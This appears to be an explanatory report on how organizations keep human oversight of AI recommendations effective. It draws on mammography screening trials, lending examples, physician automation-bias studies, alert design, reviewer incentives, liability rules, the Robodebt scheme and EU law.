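Interval cancers are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the best available measure of missed cancers, although some may have developed after the scan. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced the number of missed cancers.

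The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to women. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening. Some would probably have been found at that screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused any harm. Finding either kind raises measured sensitivity, but finding the harmless ones only exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

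The trial also can't separate the effects of the system's different parts. Sending most mammograms to one radiologist explains the saving in work, but hardly why radiologists found more cancers. Most of that increase probably came from the marks on the images.

#### Germany's normal tags and alerts

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines a different arrangement, used in the PRAIM study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious mammograms unsuspicious, an alert marked the area of concern and prompted a second look. The AI gave no assessment of the remaining mammograms.

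After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the AI, compared with 5.7 when neither did. They called back slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3), a difference that could be due to chance. Alerts that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. These could account for most of the additional cancers, unless the other radiologist would have caught many of them anyway.

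More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have figures for interval cancers, so they couldn't tell how many of these early detections helped the women.

PRAIM was not a randomized trial, and radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it mainly for the mammograms it tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this habit and found similar results with several other methods. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

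Radiologists in PRAIM also read the mammograms tagged as normal, so the study gives some indication of what would happen if these cases were fully automated. The AI group had 154,891 such mammograms. Radiologists called back 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 57%. Callbacks would have been 15% lower than without AI, and cancer detection would still have been about 17% higher.

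Those 20 cancers may understate what careful reading would find. In the group where neither radiologist used the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI classed as normal, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but the difference is consistent with the tag making some radiologists look less carefully. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked would not show up in either figure until later.

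Where the AI enters the process also affects how much work it saves. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, reviews the different arrangements and concludes that triage roughly halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second radiologist with AI may simply create more disagreements for other radiologists to settle.

### What dividing cases requires

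Selective automation needs calibrated probabilities. If an AI is right only 85% of the time when it gives a probability of 95%, the bank will automate cases it should have left to the officer. The bank can correct the probabilities by comparing past ones with what happened, but this requires knowing the outcomes. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the Swedish researchers had to wait about two years to count interval cancers.

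New cases also have to resemble the old ones, and the AI has to score them the same way. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same mammography AI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, an update like this would change which women's mammograms get a second reader. The update may be an improvement, but a hospital has to check its old cut-off before relying on it.

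People's performance changes too. The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without AI after they had started using it, so they would have needed a new *V*(*x*) within months. Someone who handles only the doubtful cases may also get worse at judging ordinary ones.

Laws, internal rules or customers may also prevent an organization from automating decisions. If people have to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability can still help. Doing so raised the fact-checkers' accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, although the AI alone would have reached 73.3%. The Swedish trial suggests a compromise in which the AI determines how much human attention each case gets. A bank could have one officer review the applications that its software classifies as clear and two review the doubtful ones.

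## Helping a person notice a wrong recommendation

If the law or the bank's rules require the loan officer to decide, the bank can still choose what he sees and when. In the earlier example, the officer who had seen the queue knew enough to reject a recommendation based on data from before the shop moved. Five measures might help him do so.

| Device | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | A record of the officer's own judgment before the advice can influence it |
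| Explanation | Reasons he can compare with what he knows |
| Stated confidence | A hint about which recommendations to check |
| Second opinion from a different model | Another reading of the evidence, useful where the two models make different mistakes |
| Alert after he has decided | A prompt to look again, but only when the software detects a possible problem |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

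If a loan officer writes "lend, long queue" before he opens the software's recommendation, and the software recommends refusal, he can see that the two judgments conflict and has a reason to ask why. Writing the note helps him in this way even though it teaches him nothing new about the shop.

People seem to defer more to an AI when they see its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's account of its own research, reports this effect in both laypeople and clinicians. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who read the model's explanation first.

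Cognitive forcing designs make people think before accepting an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested versions in which people had to decide first, wait for the advice or click to see it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) recount in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such designs reduced over-reliance. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others, and people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

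Deciding before seeing the AI's advice doesn't necessarily take longer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites an experiment in which people spent about the same time on a task whether they saw the advice before or after making their own judgment.

People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. In the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, some participants switched to wrong AI advice after giving their own answer. Deciding first may also make people cling to a wrong first answer.

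Many studies can't measure the benefit of deciding before seeing an AI's advice, because all their participants decide first. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 American physicians answered questions about a patient with chest pain, then reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. This design shows how the advice changed their answers, but it can't show whether physicians who saw the advice first would have done worse.

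### Explanations

An explanation can help a person notice an error if it includes something they can check. Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan because a shop's card takings collapsed in March. A loan officer who knows that the shop closed that month to move can see that the recommendation may be wrong. If the explanation is only that similar applicants defaulted, the officer has no specific reason to keep other applications waiting while they investigate.

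Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Designers had hoped explanations would help people tell right advice from wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports from newer evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, so an explanation that takes ten minutes to check may do little good.

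Even a true explanation can mislead. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants which of two sets of exercises would better suit a fictional person. When the AI wrongly recommended running to someone who wanted to become more flexible, it might explain that running makes the most of the effort the person can exert, which is true but has nothing to do with flexibility.

Some designers show an AI's explanation without its recommendation, so that people have to reach their own conclusion. In one study, among participants who enjoyed hard thinking less, those who saw only explanations learned more about exercise than those who also saw recommendations, but they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Both differences were only just statistically significant. If they are real, people can over-rely on an AI even after thinking its explanation through, because they find it convincing.

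### Fitting the support to the person

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether a program could choose the best form of support for each person and question. The program could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. It learned from the answers of 142 earlier participants which choice had worked best in each situation.

Buçinca and colleagues defined each situation by the question's topic, the person's results so far, whether the AI was right, and the person's need for cognition, a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. They designed one version of the program to increase correct answers to the current question and another to improve learning, which they measured with later questions that participants answered without AI.

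| | First experiment (316 people) | Second experiment (964 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 71% | 73% |
| Immediate accuracy, support chosen for accuracy compared with always showing a recommendation and explanation | Higher for people with high and low need for cognition | Higher for people with high and low need for cognition |
| Where people with support chosen for accuracy clearly beat the AI | High need for cognition (75%) | Low need for cognition (77%) |
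| Learning, support chosen for learning compared with support chosen for accuracy | Higher only for people with low need for cognition | No significant difference |
| Learning, support chosen for learning compared with always showing a recommendation and explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Immediate accuracy improved in both experiments, but learning improved only in the first, and only among half of the participants. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too few practice questions. The explanations also covered facts about exercise but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences, which participants needed to do in new cases.

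A more serious limitation of the accuracy result is that the program had information about whether the AI was right, and it often withheld the advice when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the comparison clean. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, that information also identified the right answer. The experiments therefore show that people do better when they don't see wrong advice. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would withhold some good advice and show some bad advice.

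*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns during use which support suits them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes improving people's own skills with explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make.

### A trial of confidence warnings

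*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial posted by Qazi, Ali and colleagues in June 2026, tested whether warnings help physicians catch errors. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

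The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light specific to each case.

According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A single rating of 99% therefore prevented a green light, so physicians had a reason to stay alert even when all three models gave high ratings.

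Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in, using much the same criteria as in the earlier trial of planted errors in Pakistan. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The warnings probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large.

For comparison, wrong advice lowered physicians' reasoning scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The warnings may therefore recover much of such a loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

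The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, and the trial's abstract doesn't give separate results for cases with right and wrong advice. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was right, physicians gained about 15 points when it was wrong. If the warnings instead made physicians doubt good advice and lowered their scores on those cases by 3 points, they gained about 18 points on the others, since (18.2 − 3)/2 = 7.6.

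This matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. In a clinic where only 5% are wrong, the same warnings would change the average score by

0.05 × 18.2 − 0.95 × 3 ≈ −1.9 points.

The warnings would then make physicians' decisions slightly worse on average, although preventing errors that harm patients might still justify them. If the warnings did not worsen decisions when the advice is right, they would help at any error rate.

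The trial also can't show which cue worked. The traffic light seems the more likely cause of the improvement, because it could indicate which recommendation was wrong. The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy may have reminded physicians that it makes mistakes, but it was the same for every recommendation and so didn't indicate which ones were wrong. A third group of physicians who saw only the traffic light would have helped to settle this.

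### Second opinions and shared mistakes

The traffic light was a second opinion from other models. It is less useful when those models make the same mistakes as the one giving the advice. Mistakes often overlap because developers train models on much of the same text with similar methods, and because some cases are hard for every model.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. A person takes the first model's answer and checks it whenever the second model's answer is different.

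| Share of the first model's errors that the second also makes | Errors that disagreement reveals | Errors both models make | Right answers flagged by mistake | Chance that an answer is wrong when the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10% |

If half the mistakes overlap, agreement still lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 5.6%. But a person who thinks the models err independently will estimate it at 1.2%. This is correlation neglect again, and it can leave the person more confident in a shared mistake than if only one model had made it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people who had started out right were much more likely to be misled when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

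The warning trial probably made second opinions look better than they would be in practice, because the researchers planted the errors instead of using GPT-5.1's own mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 is likely to approve it, and the other two models may too.

A second model may be more useful if it works differently from the first. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models became much less accurate when simulated patients gave biased accounts of their symptoms. Adding a reasoning model to the conversational one restored most of the lost accuracy, while rewording the instructions helped little. The study didn't test whether real patients would accept the corrected answer.

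How someone asks for the second opinion may also matter. The three models in the trial rated a recommendation included in their prompts, and models tend to agree with views stated there. A bank could instead give the second model only the loan file, ask for its own recommendation and compare the two recommendations.

### Alerts after the decision

With the first four devices, the officer still sees a recommendation for every application. Software can instead give no recommendation while he decides and alert him only if it detects a possible mistake. The alert in the German mammography study worked this way, as does a tool in Kenyan clinics.

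Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool, AI Consult, using OpenAI's models. It automatically checks the notes that clinicians enter during a visit, so it also reaches people who wouldn't have asked for help. Clinicians had to ask in an earlier version, and few did because it interrupted their work (Thitu, 2025, *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety*). The participants who supplied data for Buçinca and colleagues' program were also reluctant to ask. When they were given a button that revealed the AI's advice, those with high need for cognition clicked it 52% of the time and those with low need for cognition 21%.

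Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), of Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared clinicians with and without the AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Penda and OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and fewer recorded errors may not mean healthier patients.

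A later trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, looked at patients directly. It covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, health workers who see patients on their own, to work with or without the tool. Both groups used the same electronic records, according to the medical news service ReachMD.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment decisions. But the tool didn't significantly change patients' short-term results. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. ReachMD reports that antibiotic-related spending was lower with the tool.

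If each group had about 4,800 patients, treatment failed for about 106 with the tool and 96 without it. By a rough calculation, the true difference is between 0.4 percentage points in the tool's favor and 0.8 points against it, so the tool could have prevented a fifth of treatment failures or increased them by two-fifths. The range would be wider if the calculation accounted for patients of the same clinician, who tend to have similar results. Any short-term effect of AI Consult on patients was too small for the trial to detect, but this doesn't show that there was no effect.

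Fourteen days may also be too short to detect some of the benefit. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her find a problem she would otherwise have missed in an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the defect might not have caused obvious trouble within two weeks. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but a count of short-term failures could miss cases like this.

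### What alerts cost

Alerts take time to read, and many are false. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If an alert system flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, 95 of its 135 alerts will be false.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Recommendation right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

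Only 40 of the 135 alerts, or 30%, point to a real error. If each alert takes three minutes to investigate, the person spends nearly seven hours on them, or about ten minutes per real error.

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many false alerts that they start dismissing alerts without looking at them. False reassurance means taking the absence of an alert as proof that a recommendation is right. In this example, 10 of the 865 recommendations without an alert are wrong.

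Either reaction can eliminate the benefit. Suppose that, without alerts, a person would notice 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations, and the same share of those the system misses. Suppose also that she recognizes every error she investigates after an alert.

| What the person does | Wrong recommendations noticed |
|---|---|
| Works without alerts | 20 |
| Investigates every alert and checks the rest as before | 44 |
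| Investigates every alert and accepts the rest | 40 |
| Dismisses half the alerts and accepts the rest | 20 |
| Dismisses three-quarters of the alerts and accepts the rest | 10 |

False alerts can also lead people to reject correct recommendations. In the best case in the table, alerts help the person notice 24 more errors. If she also rejects more than 24 of the 95 correct recommendations that the system flagged, she makes more mistakes than without alerts.

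In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training reassessed mammograms with an AI's output. Sometimes they changed only their confidence, not their classification of the image, mainly because, they said, they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. They may have been falsely reassured, and this kind of extra confidence makes radiologists less likely to check the image again.

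A stricter rule reduces false alerts but misses more errors. If the system flagged only 2% of the correct recommendations and caught half of the wrong ones, it would raise 44 alerts, 25 of them real, and miss the other 25 errors. A bank might prefer this rule for small loans, while a hospital might accept many false alerts to catch a fatal drug error.

The rule also needs adjusting when the AI improves. Suppose a new version makes only 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the original alert system still catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct recommendations. It now raises 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, so only about one alert in 13 points to an actual error, and the person has even more reason to ignore the alerts.

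## Finding and correcting errors after the decision

Some wrong recommendations will get past the loan officer however the bank presents them. Suppose the software recommends refusing the shop owner because its data are from before she moved to a busier street, and the officer refuses her the loan. The bank has turned away a good customer, but its accounts don't show the mistake. To correct it, somebody has to discover that the refusal was wrong, work out why it happened, reconsider her application and find out who else the old data have harmed.

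### Tracing an error to its cause

The bank can find and correct errors after a decision only if it kept a record at the time. A useful record contains the recommendation, the date of the data behind it, the officer's judgment before he saw the recommendation, his final decision and his reason for any override. The bank adds the outcome when it becomes known.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University traces lending errors to the model, the person and the interaction between them. Each source of error needs a different fix.

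| Source | What the bank's record might show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The recommendation relied on data from before the shop moved | Update the data and look for other businesses that have moved |
| Person | The officer misread a tax return, then overrode a correct recommendation | Train the officer or add a second reader |
| Interaction | The officer had good reason to lend, then deferred to a wrong recommendation | Change when he sees the recommendation or how his manager judges overrides |

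Both the model and the way the officer used it contributed to the bank's decision to refuse the shop owner. If the bank only updates its data, the officer will be just as ready to defer to the software's next mistake, perhaps because he fears blame for overriding it.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions than either made alone.

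The algorithm was very accurate, so following it was usually right. Lu told ASU News that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators picked the right moments to disagree when the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent, for example when the factors it highlighted didn't fit together. Other differences between how people and the algorithm decided also led to disagreement, but Wang and colleagues found that these differences didn't improve the results.

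Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. They rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more risky ones. Explanations may have worked better here than in other experiments because an inconsistency is quick to spot.

Lu recommends that banks set rules for overrides and regularly review how they affect wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Such a review should use the bank's own aims. Suppose an officer made 200 loans against the software's advice and 24 of the borrowers, or 12%, defaulted. With the earlier figures for repayment and default, the bank still earned an average of

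0.88 × $2,000 − 0.12 × $10,000 = $560

per loan, so his overrides were worthwhile even though the software was "right" about 24 borrowers. If 48 had defaulted, the bank would have lost an average of $880 per loan.

Small samples can mislead the reviewer. With 24 defaults in 200 loans, the officer's long-run default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%, and the top of that range only just reaches the bank's break-even point. With 6 defaults in 50 loans, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 24%, so the bank couldn't tell whether his overrides made or lost money.

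The reasons for overrides matter too. A loan officer may lend against the software's advice because he saw a queue in the shop, or because the owner is a friend. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI model used 20,000 variables, but loan officers still added more to profits, beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved, when they collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's, for example because of personal connections or pressure to meet targets (slides for the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, 2026).

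### Outcomes that nobody sees

The bank can audit loans that an officer made against the software's advice, because it eventually learns whether the borrowers repaid. It can't do the same for refusals. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see.

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications, lends to 700 applicants and sees 35 of them default. Its records don't show how many of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, so its 5% default rate looks good whether refusing them saved or lost money. If 10% of them would have defaulted, the bank gave up an average profit of $800 on each refusal, or $240,000 in total. If 40% would have defaulted, refusing them saved $840,000.

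Retraining a bank's lending software on its repayment records doesn't correct mistaken refusals. If the software wrongly treats shops that have moved as risky, the bank will refuse them loans and so collect no evidence that they would repay. The error can last for years while the default rate among approved loans stays low.

Medical treatment can hide errors too, since a patient who stays well afterwards may never have needed it.

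One remedy is to have another officer reread a random sample of refusals without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If she reviews 100 of the 300 refusals and finds that 15 relied on outdated records, about 45 of the 300 probably did, although the number could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 70. The sample has to be random because a review of complaints would cover only applicants who suspected a mistake and had time to pursue it. But the second officer can't tell who would have repaid, and she may share the first officer's prejudices.

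Comparing officers can reveal some of the missing repayments. Suppose the bank randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 700 and sees 35 defaults, while the lenient one approves 800 and sees 50. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of applicants should be similar. The lenient officer's additional 100 loans therefore produced about 15 additional defaults, a rate of 15%. That is below the bank's break-even point of 17%, so the strict officer seems to be refusing slightly profitable loans.

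This comparison assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. If she is also better or worse at judging applicants, the result reflects her skill as well as her leniency. Chance could also move the difference of 15 defaults by about 18 in either direction, so the bank would need many more than 1,000 applications per officer. Even then, it would learn nothing about the applicants both officers refuse.

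To learn about the applicants it refuses, the bank has to lend to some of them. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applications a year and picks 200 of them at random for a loan of $5,000, a tenth of what the shop owner wanted. If gains and losses shrink in proportion, the bank earns $200 from each borrower who repays and loses $1,000 on each who defaults.

| Default rate among refused applicants | Result of the 200 trial loans | Result of lending the full amount to all 10,000 |
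|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16,000 gain | $8 million gain |
| 40% | $56,000 loss | $28 million loss |

Even at a default rate of 40%, the trial costs little compared with what the bank could gain from discovering a large error. The bank could reduce the cost further by choosing more applicants near its cut-off, where a refusal is most likely to be wrong. But $5,000 may be easier to repay than $50,000, so the trial may make the refused applicants look safer than they are. Defaults also hurt borrowers, so the bank shouldn't lend to people it has good reason to think can't repay. A hospital has even less freedom to withhold treatment just to test a prediction.

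### Paying people to check

Checking an AI's work becomes less rewarding as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The more rarely an AI errs, the more an employer has to pay to keep a reviewer attentive. The employer may reasonably decide to delay adopting a better AI, use a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or let the AI work alone and accept some failures.

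*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result. In its model, an employer can't see how hard a reviewer works and pays her based on whether her final answers are correct. A reviewer who only accepts the AI's answers is right whenever the AI is.

Suppose a reviewer can catch any AI error in a file by checking it carefully, which takes $2 worth of effort. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises her chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, so she will check only if the bonus for a correct answer is at least $2 ÷ 0.10 = $20. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be at least $200, and the employer pays it on almost every file.

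Verifying only a random sample of the reviewer's answers doesn't help. If the employer verifies one file in ten, the reviewer has only a tenth of the chance of earning the bonus, so the bonus has to be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that under more complicated payments based on accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as the AI's error rate, *p*, falls. If each correct answer adds the same amount to the payment and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For any other scheme that rewards correct answers, the minimum growth they prove is slower but still unlimited.

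Their solution is for the employer to plant some wrong AI answers and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of files contain a planted error, a bonus of $2 ÷ 0.05 = $40 is enough, however good the AI becomes.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for each correct answer | Bonus needed for each planted error caught | Average cost of the planted-error bonus per file |
|---|---|---|---|
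| 10% | $20 | $40 | $2 |
| 1% | $200 | $40 | $2 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $40 | $2 |

In the general version, a reviewer keeps working harder until

ρ × μ(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

where ρ is the share of planted errors, μ(*b*) is what the bonus *b* is worth to her, *q*′(*e*) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error, and *c*′(*e*) is what that effort costs her. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation.

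The impossibility result depends on the assumption that an employer can't fine reviewers. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a $200 fine for each missed error would give the reviewer in the example the same reason to check as a $200 bonus for each correct answer, and would cost her employer far less. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be $2,000, and few people would take a job where one lapse could cost them that much.

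Planted errors work only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers to resemble its natural mistakes, or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but the employer needs a large enough collection of them. A bank could plant a wrong address or an outdated sales figure more easily than a wrong prediction about whether somebody will repay, because it knows the correct address or figure. It would also have to keep planted errors from affecting real applicants.

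Wharton also recommends using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Selective automation applies the same idea to individual cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so paying for human attention is likely to achieve the least in those cases.

### Who should pay for the harm

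A wrong decision can harm someone who had no part in making it, such as a patient who has an unnecessary operation. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) analyzes whether the user of an AI or its manufacturer should pay for such harm.

In one model, the manufacturer of an AI chooses how accurate to make it and what to charge for it. The user then decides how much effort to put into her own judgment. In a medical version, the AI predicts whether a patient has a disease, and the doctor's effort can reveal whether treatment would help a patient who has it. If the AI predicts disease, the doctor treats the patient unless she has learned that treatment would be useless.

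If the doctor knows how accurate the AI is, making her fully liable is best for society. She then takes as much care as the possible harm justifies. She will also pay more for a more accurate AI because it reduces her expected liability, so the manufacturer has a reason to improve its accuracy.

Automation bias changes this result. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases but the doctor thinks it is wrong in only 2%. Treating a healthy patient does $10,000 of harm, and there is a 50% chance that treatment would be useless even for someone with the disease. In the model, the value of finding out whether treatment would help is

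(chance that the AI is wrong) × (chance that treatment is useless) × (harm).

For society this is 0.10 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $500, but the doctor thinks it is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100, so she makes too little effort.

The manufacturer can also exploit her mistake. If she thinks the AI is already nearly perfect, she will pay little for an improvement, so the manufacturer will invest too little in accuracy. If she overestimates how much each improvement helps, she will overpay, and the manufacturer will invest more than the improvement is worth.

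Making the manufacturer pay part of the damages gives it a more direct interest in the real error rate. But the doctor pays less when she is wrong, which weakens her incentive to check. If she bore only half the liability, she would value the same information at $50 instead of $100. Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing liability is better than full user liability only if its combined effects on accuracy and effort reduce the total cost to society.

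The case for sharing liability is strongest when users exaggerate the benefit of each improvement. Bearing part of the liability then leads the manufacturer to reduce the AI's excessive accuracy, and users may check more because they trust it less. When users underestimate the benefit of improvements, sharing liability can backfire. A better AI makes users less careful, so a manufacturer that has to pay for some of their mistakes may improve it even less.

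The model assumes that the manufacturer has no competitors and that both sides can pay any damages. It doesn't show how large the manufacturer's share should be for a real product. Obidzinski and Oytana note that the European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to cover software, but withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025.

### Appeals and the Robodebt scheme

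An appeal can sometimes prevent harm that liability would only compensate afterward. To appeal, the shop owner needs to know that software influenced the refusal, which facts about her it used and whom to contact. Whoever hears her appeal needs to be able to change the decision. If the appeal succeeds, the bank should also look for other applicants whose records contain the same mistake, because most of them won't appeal.

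Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government corrects individual cases but not the system. Robodebt applied rules automatically and did not use AI. From 2015 to 2019, it took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and used the result to identify people who had supposedly earned more than they reported.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits while earning nothing. Averaging her income would make it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government would then tell her to repay benefits she had been entitled to.

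Before Robodebt, officials investigated such differences themselves, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove that the calculation was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law, but the government went ahead. Tribunal members later ruled repeatedly, on appeal, that an average didn't prove a debt. The government accepted the rulings for the people who had appealed and didn't contest them in court, but it kept using averages against everyone else.

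The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone to raise Robodebt debts in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and announced refunds in May 2020. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. The scheme harmed welfare recipients first, and the royal commission heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Taxpayers later paid for the compensation.

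### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The systems should enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, and must allow them to disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

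These duties don't yet apply. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already applies to all kinds of software. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. When a company relies on a contract or consent, people can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

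A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

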